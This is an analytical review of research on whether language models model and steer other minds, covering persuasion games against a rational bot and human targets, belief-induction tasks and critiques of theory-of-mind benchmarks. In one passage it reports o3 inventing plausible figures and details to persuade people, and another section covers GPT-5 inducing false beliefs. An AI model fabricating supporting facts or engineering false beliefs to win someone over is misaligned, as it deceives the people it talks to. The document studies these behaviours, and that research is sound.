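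The targets still didn't do well. The persuader's proposal is never the best one for a fully informed target, and the average target in role-play earned a bonus of only nine cents.

Another possible explanation is that o3 says more than people do. Its messages averaged about 250 characters, close to the limit of 300, while people's averaged 80 to 100. An extra fact can lose the game against the bot, but a person may ignore it or even be impressed. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have learned in training that long, informative answers earn rewards, without understanding why finding out about the target would help.

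Their own statistics give this explanation little support. In a statistical model of the role-play results that controlled for who the persuader was, longer messages were associated with fewer wins (p = 0.012), and the number of facts disclosed made no detectable difference. Neither had a clear effect in the real-value games. These results are not conclusive, because o3's messages were so much longer than people's that the effect of length is hard to separate from other differences between o3 and people.

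Finally, a persuader can change how much an attribute matters to the target. In the school lunch game, o3 argued that too many options lead children to choose less healthy food and throw more of it away. It didn't deny that A offered more choice, but used what the target liked about A as a reason against it. The target said they were beginning to change their mind, and eventually chose B. The bot's values are fixed, so the same argument would have had no effect on it.

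o3 also supported this argument with a figure for food waste that the game had not given it. In a real-values game about ocean energy, it told the target that 2% of project revenue would go to restoring kelp and coral. The rules forbid misreporting a proposal's effects, but o3 invented details around them, as it had with the bot. The bot ignores such details, while a person in the game has no way to check them. Some of o3's success with people may therefore come from plausible fabrication, which doesn't require much knowledge of the listener.

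Moore and colleagues think changes in values explain why persuaders did so much better with people's real values than they would have done with the bot. But they surveyed those values only before the conversation, so they can't confirm this. Survey errors would produce a similar gap, because the bot's formula would then use values the target never had.

### From few questions to no model

The claim that o3 persuaded people without modelling them is based mainly on how few questions it asked and how few of its winning conversations would have persuaded the bot. Moore and colleagues say o3 used the same approach with people that had failed with the bot, asking few questions and sharing many facts. With real values, it disclosed 5.1 facts per game when it couldn't see the target's values and 4.9 when it could.

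In role-play, o3 asked 2.2 questions per game in the revealed condition and 0.4 in the hidden condition. A persuader that asks questions to fill gaps in its knowledge should ask more in the hidden condition. This is some of the best evidence that o3's questions were not really attempts to learn about the target.

But a persuader doesn't need to ask questions to track someone who is already explaining what they think. In the school lunch game, the target had mentioned animal welfare and student choice. o3 assured them that B would help animals just as much as A, then attacked the value of having more choices. When the target asked about C, o3 objected that it would do nothing for animal welfare. These replies fit what the target had said and would have been poor ones for someone who disliked spending money on animals. One conversation can't show how o3 usually behaves, and animal welfare is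 an obvious topic in a discussion of meat. Still, the count of appeals would record a conversation like this as showing almost no interest in the target.

The comparison with the bot has a similar limitation. It shows that o3 didn't win by selecting the two right facts, but a persuader with a good model of its target might instead work out which of the target's values to attack. The bot's formula doesn't account for that strategy.

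Human persuaders behaved much like o3 in these respects. In 2025, Moore and colleagues had suggested that people's habit of asking questions might suit real listeners better than the bot, but people asked real listeners far fewer questions than they asked the bot. This may be partly because the bot's standard reply reminds them that it will answer questions about what it knows and likes.

Moore and colleagues interpret the drop in the number of questions people asked as a sign that people use planning theory of mind selectively, when nothing easier will work. They interpret o3's low number of questions as a sign that it lacks the ability. The earlier result with the bot, where people did better than o3, justifies treating the two differently. The games with human targets add strong evidence that persuasion doesn't require the ability the bot was designed to test, but much less evidence about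 whether o3 has it.

Moore and colleagues suggest a further experiment, based on psychologists' distinction between targets who think carefully about an argument and targets who go by surface cues, such as how confident or detailed it sounds. They predict that people may be more persuasive than o3 with careful targets, because people can design an argument for the particular person. If o3 did just as well with careful targets, it would be harder to attribute its success to surface cues.

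### The excluded games

The percentages so far exclude many of the games that people finished. Moore and colleagues dropped every game in which the target's first choice, made before any conversation, was not the best one given the target's values and the facts on the screen. The rule is reasonable because such a target may have misunderstood the game or may not really hold those values. But it removed between 39% and 56% of the completed games in each role-play condition. With real values, it removed about half of the games with human persuaders and three quarters of those with o3, including 78% in o3's revealed condition.

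Moore and colleagues planned 200 games per condition but reduced this to 100, before looking at the data, because so many participants dropped out. With real values, o3 had 23 hidden games and 18 revealed ones. Even if every game were independent, 10 wins out of 23 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 63%.

The difference in exclusions between o3 and people probably arose because the two groups of targets differed by chance in how carefully they read the instructions or how well the survey captured their values. Nothing o3 said could have caused it, because targets made their first choice before reading any messages. This is a problem because, if the groups did differ in these ways, some of the difference in success may also come from the targets.

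Moore and colleagues repeated their tests with all the completed games included. They report these results as regression estimates, which convert to approximate success rates:

| Real values | Hidden, after exclusions | Hidden, all games | Revealed, after exclusions | Revealed, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 37% | 56% | 54% | 57% |
| o3 | 43% | 75% | 94% | 85% |

Without the exclusions, two of the comparisons change: o3's lead over people in the hidden condition becomes significant (p = 0.007), and its gain from seeing the target's values is no longer significant (p = 0.127). The exclusion rule therefore affects what the experiment seems to show about modelling. With the exclusions, o3 did far better when it could see what the target valued, which suggests it used the information. When nothing is excluded, o3 did well whether or not it had the information, which fits the claim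 that it persuades people without modelling them.

Including all the games isn't clearly better, though. Targets who failed the check had started with one of the other two proposals, one of which was the persuader's. The converted figures imply that o3 won nearly nine out of ten of the excluded hidden games, but in some of these the target may have agreed with o3 from the start. A fairer analysis would exclude only the targets who already agreed with the persuader.

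Moore and colleagues also tested seven hypotheses in each experiment, which makes it more likely that at least one result is a fluke. After a standard correction for this, o3's lead in the revealed condition with real values is just short of significance when the exclusions are applied (p = 0.051).

The role-play games are less realistic than the ones with real values, but they give stronger evidence that o3 can persuade people without first asking what they know or want. o3's lead in the revealed condition remains significant after the correction, whether or not the excluded games are counted. Counting them changes its success rate in the hidden condition only from 51% to about 57%, and either way, seeing the target's knowledge and values did not help it significantly.

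## The case that models can model and steer beliefs when the task calls for it

o3's losses to the rational bot, and the few questions it asked people, show how it behaved without encouragement. They don't settle what it is able to do. Since o3 usually won once it could see the target's knowledge and values, perhaps all it lacked in the hidden condition was the initiative to ask, which a better prompt could supply. The best evidence for this view comes from versions of MindGames that encouraged models to ask, and from a test in which GPT-5 beat people at giving characters specified beliefs.

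### Encouraging models to ask

In 2025, Moore and colleagues tried four variants of the hidden condition. Each model played only 20 games per variant, compared with 200 of the standard game, and no people took part.

One variant of the game avoids words like "think" and "believe" in its instructions. The persuader is a scientist whose experiments use up or produce rare metals, and who needs an automated screening system to approve a particular experiment. The system has preferences about the metals and incomplete information about the experiments, so the game has the same structure as before.

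Another variant keeps the usual story but adds a hint to ask the other player how much they like an attribute or what they know about a proposal, and to assume the answers will be truthful.

A third variant first gives the model an example of a complete winning game, in which the persuader asks about the target's knowledge and values, then discloses only the necessary facts. The example has the same cover story as the game the model then plays, but different values and effects, so copying its disclosures wouldn't work.

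The last variant replaces free text with a form. On each turn, the model can ask the target what it values, what it knows or which proposal it prefers, and can disclose facts. Moore and colleagues describe this as a choice between asking and disclosing, though the model may do both in the same turn. The model can't argue for its proposal in any other way.

o1-preview won about 20% of its standard games, 60% after seeing the example game and 80% with the form. The last figure is about the same as its score in the revealed condition. With 20 games each, the true rates could be anywhere from about 39% to 78% for the example game and from about 58% to 92% for the form, but both ranges are well above 20%. Moore and colleagues report no such gain from the other two variants, although all four led o1-preview to ask about everything relevant in more games.

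DeepSeek-R1 asked more questions and won more games only with the form. The non-reasoning models asked more questions in every variant, in some cases covering everything relevant in every game, but won no more often than before.

Copying the example can't explain most of o1-preview's gain. Suppose it had copied the questions, learned which four facts the target was missing, and then disclosed two of them at random. There are six possible pairs and usually only one wins, so it would have won about 17% of its games. To win 60%, it must often have used the answers to work out which facts would change the target's choice. The non-reasoning models apparently couldn't do this, which is why asking questions didn't help them.

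The result with the form is harder to interpret because the form did more than encourage questions, and some of the improvement may come from its other changes. The target's answers came back as lists of numbers, with 1 for an attribute it liked. The instructions also stated that the target doesn't know about any effect missing from its answer. The model's choices went straight to the bot, so GPT-4o no longer had to classify its messages and couldn't misread them.

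### Is failing to ask a lack of ability?

Moore and colleagues reply that knowing what to ask is part of theory of mind, and that people did better than the models without needing special prompting.

This is a good reply if the question is what models do by default. In an ordinary conversation, nobody prompts a persuader to ask about the other person's values. A persuader that asks only when prompted will often miss what it needs to know, even if it could have used the answer well.

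But the reply doesn't show that models lack the ability. Good questions may be evidence that a persuader has a model of its target, but a lack of questions is much weaker evidence that it has none. A salesperson can know that customers want different things and still launch into a prepared pitch. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) cites the psychologist Ian Apperly for the similar point that people who have the concept of a mental state don't necessarily use it spontaneously. Moore and colleagues' human persuaders asked real listeners fewer than two questions per game, and nobody concluded from this that they lacked a theory of mind.

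The non-mental variant also counts somewhat against the reply. If o1-preview struggled only with reasoning about minds, it should have more easily discovered which metals a screening system was programmed to favour. It asked more questions in this version, but Moore and colleagues report no improvement in its results. That suggests a more general weakness at finding out what it doesn't know and using it. But this evidence is weak, because a moderate improvement could easily go undetected in 20 games, and a system with preferences and incomplete information is a lot like a mind.

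The example game also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, because people could learn from their earlier games. After a single example, o1-preview won about twice as often as the average person. But an ideal game teaches much more than one's own first attempt, and people might improve just as much if they saw one.

o3 asked questions in the hidden condition and still lost almost every game, which is the main problem for the claim that models lack only initiative. An example game might have helped o3 ask earlier or use the answers better, but Moore and colleagues ran the variants only on the earlier models.

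The dispute is partly about whether "theory of mind" should include the initiative to ask. The variants suggest that o1-preview could plan around a target's beliefs and values once it had learned them through conversation, which is more than its standard score showed, but not that it could reliably work out on its own what it needed to learn. One example game in the prompt largely removes this weakness, and anyone can add one, so the weakness doesn't much limit what the model can be used for.

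### Giving a character a belief

In June 2026, Slater and colleagues published NCP-ExploreToM, a test of belief steering that doesn't involve persuasion by talking. NCP stands for "non-conversational planning". The test builds on ExploreToM, in which a model reads generated stories and answers questions about what the characters believe. In the new version, the model is given target beliefs and has to act until the characters hold them.

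The model can send a character into or out of a room, move an object to another room or into or out of a container, or change one of the object's properties, such as a laptop's charge. The characters go where the model sends them and otherwise only watch. They see everything that happens in their own room and nothing elsewhere, and they know what is in a container only if they saw it go in. A program tracks what each character believes, and the model passes only if all of its goals are met at the end.

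In a small example from the instructions for human participants, the player must make three things true: Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in the reception. Everyone starts in the same room, and the player must be in the same room as an object to move it.

| Step | Laptop | Olivia | Where Olivia believes the laptop is |
|---|---|---|---|
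| Take Olivia and the laptop to the break room | Break room | Break room | Break room |
| Send Olivia to the cafeteria | Break room | Cafeteria | Break room |
| Move the laptop to the reception | Reception | Cafeteria | Break room |

The order matters because if the player moves the laptop before sending Olivia away, she sees it go and no longer believes that it is in the break room. This is much like the Sally-Anne task, except that the player has to arrange the events instead of only answering questions about them.

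The harder goals concern beliefs about beliefs. Suppose the goal is for another character, Liam, to correctly believe that Olivia is wrong about where the laptop is. The player can bring Liam to the break room with Olivia, where he watches her notice the laptop, and keep him there after she leaves. If the player then takes the laptop away in front of Liam, he knows that it is gone and that Olivia didn't see this happen.

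Slater and colleagues started with 24 basic goals and combined up to three at a time to make 120 goals. They set each goal in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which gave 600 tasks. In 440 of these, at least one character has to end up with a false belief.

The study tested six models and 40 people recruited through Prolific. Each person attempted 15 tasks, and together they covered every task once. They used a visual version in which they dragged characters and objects between rooms, because people in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with a text version. They also had to pass two practice tasks, with up to five attempts at each, before taking part. The visual version and the practice requirement probably raised the human score, which makes it more impressive that a model beat it.

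### GPT-5's lead and the gap between true and false beliefs

GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform people. Slater and colleagues report the results for true beliefs as variances and differences between groups, which convert to the percentages in this table:

| | True beliefs (160 tasks) | False beliefs (440 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% |
| People | 89% | 55% |
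| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | Under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% |

GPT-5's lead over people comes entirely from the false-belief tasks, where it scored 25 points higher. The two were level on the true-belief tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and people did not differ significantly on the false-belief tasks.

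Every model, like the human group, induced true beliefs more easily than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for efforts to align AI with human interests, since it suggests that models may be better at honest influence than at deception. In a summary for Prolific, where one of them works, they call it "a modest piece of reassurance".

Even that may be too optimistic. The gap is only 8 points for GPT-5, the most capable model in the test, compared with 34 points for people. It can also be explained by the extra planning needed to create a false belief, even for a player with no preference for honesty. The player can give Olivia a true belief about the laptop just by making sure she sees it, but giving her a false one requires showing her one thing, getting her out of the way, and then changing it.

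The scores of the two Haiku models, both small models from 2024, support this explanation. The models did about as well as people at inducing true beliefs but almost never induced a false one. They may have passed the true-belief tasks by putting everything where the goals required and letting the characters see it, without considering anyone's point of view. The results for false beliefs are therefore better evidence of planning theory of mind.

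Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a spectator test by generating a story in which the same beliefs came about and asking the models questions about it. On false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly for 84% of the stories but brought about the beliefs in only 34% of the tasks. The two larger Claude models showed a similar gap. GPT-5 passed 77% of the question versions and 80% of the action versions, not a significant difference. This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view, because Moore and colleagues had found that models predicted beliefs well but planned around them badly, and that weakness seems to have disappeared in a later model, at least in this setting.

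However, GPT-5's results on the two versions didn't match task by task. In 74 tasks, it induced the false beliefs but wrongly answered a question about a story with the same outcome. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that training models to act may have made them better at tasks in that format. Another possible reason is that a player can choose the simplest way to induce a belief, while a reader has to follow the way the story does it.

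Slater and colleagues also found GPT-5 less robust than people when the setting changed. Its overall success rate had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across the five settings, compared with about 1 point for people. The researchers suggest that models may depend more on associations between words than on a single general ability. With 120 tasks per setting, however, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 3.5 points for GPT-5, which weakens this evidence. The evidence is stronger for true beliefs, where the standard deviation was about 10 points and chance would explain at most about 6.

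The test leaves out most of what makes people hard to persuade. It doesn't include free conversation, so a character can't doubt what it sees, ask why it has to go to the cafeteria, or refuse. The characters also have no desires, and Slater and colleagues acknowledge that the goals have no motive. A persuader in MindGames has to consider how a fact will affect what the target wants, while a player here only has to consider what each character has seen.

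The player also knows where everyone starts and controls everything they see afterwards, so it never has to find out what anyone believes. In that respect, the test resembles the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 had already beaten people. GPT-5's success shows that a model can plan several steps ahead to produce a belief, including a false one, but not that it would find out what a stranger believes before trying to change it.

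### Newer models when the belief is hidden

Nobody appears to have published MindGames results for any model later than o3, or to have checked the negative finding on current models. A few other interactive tests have used later models, but none involves persuading someone in conversation.

The closest parallel to the hidden and revealed conditions is a game of hide-and-seek in which Xie and colleagues had models choose repeatedly between two options against scripted opponents. The seeker wins a round if the two players' choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. Some of the opponents form a belief about what the model will do next, update it after every round and act on it. Because these opponents are scripted, Xie and colleagues know exactly what they believe at each point.

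On 54 decisions from recorded games, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the best option 67% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96% of the time when it was given the true belief. In a separate set of games, its estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points, while always answering "50%" would have been off by only about 11.

Like o3, GPT-5.4 was therefore much better at using a belief than at discovering one. A lack of initiative can't explain this, because the model can't ask questions in this game and has to infer the belief from the opponent's actions. But these beliefs seldom moved far from 50%, which left little to detect, and a person might find them just as hard to infer. Xie and colleagues also note that a simple rule could turn a supplied belief into a good choice, so the 96% isn't strong evidence of a rich model of the opponent.

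*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, on cooperative tasks in a simulated house. Each agent has private information and can send only a limited number of messages, so it has to work out what its partners need to know. *EnactToM* included only tasks that agents could complete when they all knew each other's private information. On the harder half of the tasks, no model completed any task in all three of its attempts. When asked directly what another agent knew, the models were right 45% of the time on average. Most of the failures examined involved problems such as an agent not passing on information that a partner needed.

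The score of zero is partly a product of the design, so it is not clear evidence that current models can't act on what they know about others. A program wrote the harder tasks from examples, most of which GPT-5.4 and other models had already failed. On the easier half, GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 17.5% of its attempts, but it did no better when asked directly what the other agents knew. Two versions of Gemini did better at the tasks than at the questions. The models' trouble on the easier tasks was therefore not simply a failure to use what they could report.

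Training may help with the inference itself. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes an agent that learned to infer its opponents' private information by playing against itself. Its inferences became more accurate during training but remained imperfect. When the researchers replaced these inferences with random beliefs, the agent earned lower rewards in both games they tried, so its choices depended on what it had inferred.

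There is also some evidence that newer models reason about hidden motives unprompted. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents represent employees in a simulated workplace, some of whom secretly want to avoid a colleague, Bob. In 62 runs, an agent considered whether another employee might be avoiding Bob too, though nobody had said so. One agent reasoned that Carol might have her own reasons for avoiding him. It stopped pressing Carol's agent and privately offered that they take the staffing question to a third colleague, Mary.

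The agent guessed at a motive nobody had mentioned and changed its approach to suit, which is the kind of initiative o1-preview seemed to lack. But the agents usually reached the idea by reasoning from their own employee's secret. Assuming that others share that secret is a useful shortcut in an office where several people are avoiding Bob, but it would fail with a colleague whose reasons were different.

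## The case that current tests cannot tell modelling from shortcuts

One view is that neither o3's losses to the rational bot nor o1-preview's wins after it saw an example game show how the persuader worked, because a persuader can win without modelling its target and lose despite modelling it well. Moore and colleagues, however, take o3's losses as a sign that it doesn't model its target, and someone impressed by o1-preview's wins could conclude that models do have this ability.

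Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement over whether models have a theory of mind to two meanings of "having" one. It can mean that a model gives the answers a person would give, or that it reaches them the way a person does. For example, a person who sees Sally look in the basket may conclude that she believes the marble is there. A model that reads about the same action may reach the same conclusion by a different computation. Most tests check whether the model's answers match a person's, but researchers often use the results to argue about whether the computations match.

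A program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as one that multiplies, as long as the numbers are in the table. Hu and colleagues also describe a robot that passes the mirror test. In this test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises itself by touching the dot when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program the robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects red. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be valid for children.

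The literature looks contradictory partly because papers test different things, so papers that reach opposite conclusions can both be right. Those that credit models with theory of mind mostly show that the models' answers match people's. Michal Kosinski, for example, found that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Papers that deny models have theory of mind mostly alter the tasks to show that models reach their answers differently from people.

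Win rates alone can't establish that people reason causally about the target while o3 relies on associations, because that claim is about *f*. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues make the same criticism of benchmarks in general in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They tested whether GPT-4o has a coherent causal model of mental states and behaviour, and concluded that it doesn't have one in the relevant sense.

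Even when a persuader succeeds, its method matters because it determines what happens in cases nobody has tested. The lookup table fails on the first pair of numbers it doesn't contain, and a persuader with a stock of good arguments may fail with the first target who wants something unusual. Hu and colleagues therefore favour tests that keep the principle and change the situation. In one benchmark, AGENT, a model learns from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge, and then has to understand a character who saves effort by going through a hole in a barrier. By contrast, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, regardless of how the solution works internally.

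### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer and colleagues think most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they test whether a model can predict a partner, not whether it adapts to one. Testers can usually assume that people who can predict a partner will also adapt, since someone who knows their opponent is about to play Rock will play Paper, but language models don't always do this.

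In the simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Riemer and colleagues measured regret, the average gap between the best possible reward and the reward the model earned:

regret = (1/*T*) Σ (*r\*ₜ* − *rₜ*),

where *T* is the number of rounds, *rₜ* is the model's reward in round *t*, and *r\*ₜ* is the reward of a player who responds perfectly. A player who chooses at random has a regret of about 1. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's next move, and worked out what its regret would have been if it had acted on its predictions.

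| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted the opponent's next move correctly but played about as badly as random choice. Giving a model the opponent's next move didn't fully fix its play either. With this information, Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24, nearly three times that of the counting program, which had to infer the opponent's habit.

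By contrast, the small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 played almost perfectly but predicted badly, so a spectator test would have underrated it. GPT-5 showed a milder version of this when it induced false beliefs in 74 tasks but misjudged a story with the same outcome. The distilled model's success was also narrow, because its regret in the same game rose to 0.91 against a tit-for-tat opponent, whose moves depend on the other player's.

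Prediction scores also depend heavily on how the tester asks. Mixtral was right 97% of the time when Riemer and colleagues took its prediction from its next-word probabilities, but 34% when they had it reason first, close to the one-third expected from guessing.

These results are a good reason to prefer interactive tests, but such tests don't identify the mechanism behind a model's success. The counting program adapted better than nearly every language model by keeping a tally of past moves and trying out responses. It has no concept of an opponent with desires or beliefs. Riemer and colleagues can accept this, because they define the ability by what it achieves. Anyone who wants to know whether a persuader models its target still has to rule out a similar shortcut.

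### Succeeding without a model of the target

The best-known worry is memorisation. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) warns that the false-belief task is likely to appear in the data developers use in the later stages of training. New stories help only for a while. Hu and colleagues describe "training away", in which a developer adds each published failure to the model's training. The model then passes those items and seems more sophisticated, but it may only have gained the equivalent of a new lookup-table entry for each mistake.

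Their remedy is to test open models that don't change after release. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn did this in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), using 17 open-weight models and a balanced set of 192 versions of the false-belief test. When MindGames was new, models were less likely to have memorised it than the classic stories, because a solver generated the games. But Moore and colleagues have published their data and code, so later models may have trained on them.

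A model can also pass an unfamiliar test by using cues in the wording. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen by relying only on where forks are usually kept. A tester can remove this cue by starting the fork in the bedroom in half of the stories. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), researchers built ToMi, a widely used benchmark, after finding patterns that models could exploit in earlier benchmarks.

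MindGames also has shortcuts that work better than disclosing facts at random. A persuader could mention the nine facts in random order, one per message, ask each time which proposal the bot prefers, and stop as soon as the bot switches to the right one. It would win if both winning facts came up before either spoiling fact. Those four facts can come up in 24 orders, 4 of which meet this condition, so the persuader would win at least 17% of its games. That is more than twice the best rate for random disclosure and about the same as o1-preview's win rate, although the persuader never asks what the bot likes.

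Another shortcut is to ask which proposal the bot currently prefers, reveal every fact about that proposal and the model's own, and never mention the third. This always wins the earlier example game, because both spoiling facts concern B. It would fail in games where a spoiling fact concerns either of the two proposals the model discusses. The o1-preview win that Moore and colleagues published looks a lot like this. Once the bot said it currently preferred C, the model talked only about A and C until the bot switched.

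Neither shortcut requires any idea of why the bot prefers one proposal to another. A tester could write a persuader program for each shortcut and use the programs' scores as the baseline, or discard the games they win. Until someone does this, it is also hard to say how much of people's 29% success rate in the hidden condition reflects modelling.

Persuaders can also look perceptive because information has leaked, which is a danger when one language model writes both sides of a dialogue, a cheap way to produce a large dataset. *Persuasion Should Be Double-Blind* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who likes popular attractions but suddenly brings up the crowds. The persuader's assigned strategy was to argue for avoiding tourist areas, and the tourist's remark makes that argument for it, so the persuader appears more effective than it was.

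Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check dialogues for signs that the target had access to the persuader's strategy or knowledge. About 98% of dialogues between people passed, compared with 79% of those in DailyPersuasion, a dataset GPT-4 generated. In the researchers' own dataset, where separate agents play the two roles and the persuader can't see the target's mental state, 96% passed.

Separating the roles is the obvious remedy, but Zhang and colleagues' procedure still gives the persuader some of the information. An observer compares the persuader's guess about the target's mental state with the truth. If the guess is wrong, the observer gives feedback, and the persuader writes a new dialogue based on the corrected guess. This is a sensible way to produce good examples of persuasion, but in a test it would reveal what the persuader was supposed to discover.

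### Failing despite having one

In 2023, Tomer Ullman altered a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Models had correctly said that Sam would believe the label, but they gave the same answer when Ullman made the bag transparent. Natalie Shapira and colleagues found similar failures on a wider range of tasks and attributed the models' earlier successes to shallow heuristics.

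FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, lists Ullman's study as a failed replication of Kosinski's. But Ullman changed the tasks, so this label is right only if the altered stories test the same ability as the originals, and researchers disagree about whether they do. A model might understand that people believe what they see and still not work out that Sam can see through the plastic. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, now make this point. They add that, in another team's tests, people also did worse on the altered stories, although models did worse still.

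Later work has weakened the original interpretation. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues examined why models fail the altered stories and found that the models often miss a common-sense inference, such as that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This supports Hu and colleagues' point, although working out what someone can see is arguably part of theory of mind too.

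De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that reasoning models also cope better with altered tasks and prompts. The researchers think the models have become more reliable at finding the right solution, not that they have acquired a new kind of reasoning about minds. If so, some earlier failures were due to a general lack of reliability. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) still report in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that studies usually find some sensitivity to characters' beliefs, but less than people show, and that it breaks down under small changes.

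The wording of a story can mislead a model too. In one of Shapira's items, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says video, and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. A reader who assumes that writers mention things for a reason may take "confusingly" as a hint that somebody will be confused, and wrongly answer that the engineer expects video files. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative may make them worse at ignoring such hints. They recommend control questions for whatever else a task requires, such as whether Sam can see the popcorn. They also recommend testing people on the same items instead of assuming that people would answer them all correctly.

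Persuasion games demand much more than these stories do. The memory load in MindGames may lower people's scores. Testers could check this by giving people a running list of what they had said and heard. Memory is a less likely cause of o1-preview's losses, as Moore and colleagues argued in 2025, because the model did well in the revealed games, which contain the same information.

Trouble planning over several turns is a more plausible explanation for the models' losses. In the hidden condition, a persuader has to ask questions that don't persuade anyone before making its case. A model could understand the target's answers perfectly and still be bad at waiting to make its case. The rare-metals version of the game was too small a test to show whether models have the same trouble when there is no mind to reason about.

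A better control would be a bot that states its knowledge and values in its first reply, without being asked. If o3 then won about as often as in the revealed condition, its problem would be getting the information. If it still lost, it would have trouble using information that arrives in conversation.

GPT-4o, the program that reads the messages, can also make mistakes. In Moore and colleagues' audit, it missed disclosures as well as 3 of the 17 messages in which the human rater saw an appeal. The bot doesn't answer appeals or learn disclosed facts that GPT-4o misses. A persuader who did everything right could therefore lose, while one who disclosed a spoiling fact could still win.

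Misreadings can also help a persuader. In its published win, o1-preview opened by saying that proposal A "reduces public trust issues", which most people would take to mean that A would increase public trust. GPT-4o interpreted this as a disclosure that A lowers public trust. A did lower public trust, and the bot disliked public trust, so the misreading favoured A. The misreading may not have decided the game, because o1-preview later conceded that A might lower trust at first.

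The audit wouldn't have detected this error because it checked only whether GPT-4o and the rater agreed that a message contained a disclosure or an appeal, not what it disclosed. The version of MindGames with a form avoids the problem by having the persuader select its facts from a menu, but the persuader then can't use its own words. Testers could keep the free text and have the persuader confirm which facts it meant to disclose.

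### How the choice of target bends the result

The rational bot is harder to persuade than most people in some ways and easier in others. It volunteers nothing and keeps its earlier choice when there is a tie, but it also truthfully answers every question it recognises and takes everything at face value. It infers nothing when the persuader says a lot about A and C and nothing about B. A suspicious person might ask about B, and the persuader would then have to reveal a spoiling fact or avoid the question.

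Tests with this bot therefore understate what a persuader could do with a talkative listener and overstate what it could do with a wary one. Testers could program bots that differ in one of these respects at a time to show how much each contributes.

People playing a role bring their own opinions to it. In one role-play game about school lunches, the target's assigned values concerned the budget, student choice and animal welfare. The target objected that children need meat for protein, which was not among the assigned values o3 could see. o3 spent much of the conversation on objections from outside the game and lost. Such a loss is weak evidence of whether o3 could use the values it had been shown. Moore and colleagues excluded targets whose first choice didn't fit their assigned values, but a target can choose correctly at the start and argue from their own opinions later. Asking targets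 to explain their final choice would reveal some of these cases.

A simulated target costs less than a human participant and can follow a detailed profile, but it may be persuadable in ways that people are not. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o played every target and was also one of the five models tested as persuaders. A model that argues with a copy of itself could do well by choosing arguments that would persuade it, without considering the profile. Its results would then probably exaggerate its skill with people. Using targets from several developers would reduce the problem.

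Whether simulated targets can stand in for people is a separate question. The cleanest test is to give the same persuader human and simulated targets with the same knowledge and values, then compare how often it succeeds and what it has to say to do so. Comparing existing dialogues is less informative. The human dialogues Zhang and colleagues used are all about donating to charity, while the generated ones cover dozens of subjects, so a difference between them could come from the topic.

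### Finding out what the target believes

The belief readout can mislead even with a good target. Zhang and colleagues rated three sets of dialogues in two ways. For the first rating, GPT-3.5 took the target's role and judged whether the dialogue was convincing. For the second, a language model inferred the target's beliefs and desires from the dialogue, then judged whether the persuader had addressed them.

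| Dialogues | Convincing to an imagined target | Addressed beliefs and desires |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 89% | 80% |
| DailyPersuasion | 91% | 55% |
| Zhang and colleagues' dataset | 91% | 82% |

The simulated target rated all three sets about equally convincing, although they differed greatly on the other measure. If that measure is even roughly right, a persuader can get a high rating from a simulated target while ignoring what the target believes and wants.

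A weakness of the other measure is that the judge has to infer the target's mental state from the dialogue it is rating. Zhang and colleagues also built their dataset around the theory behind this measure, so the measure's high score is partly a result of that design. When the tester has written down the target's beliefs in advance, as they had, the judge should use that record.

Four computer science students also judged which of two dialogues was more persuasive. This is a useful check on the automatic ratings, but the students were onlookers, so their answers show which dialogue they expected to work, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

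Asking the target directly is closer to what researchers want to know, but people who guess the purpose of a study may give the answer they think is expected. The purpose wasn't hard to guess in MindGames, where the instructions told human targets, "You should listen to the other player to help make your choice." In one game with real values, the target agreed with the persuader's first message and with nearly everything after it, at one point calling the persuader's proposal "the best option". That person may have been convinced, polite or in a hurry, and the final choice doesn't show which.

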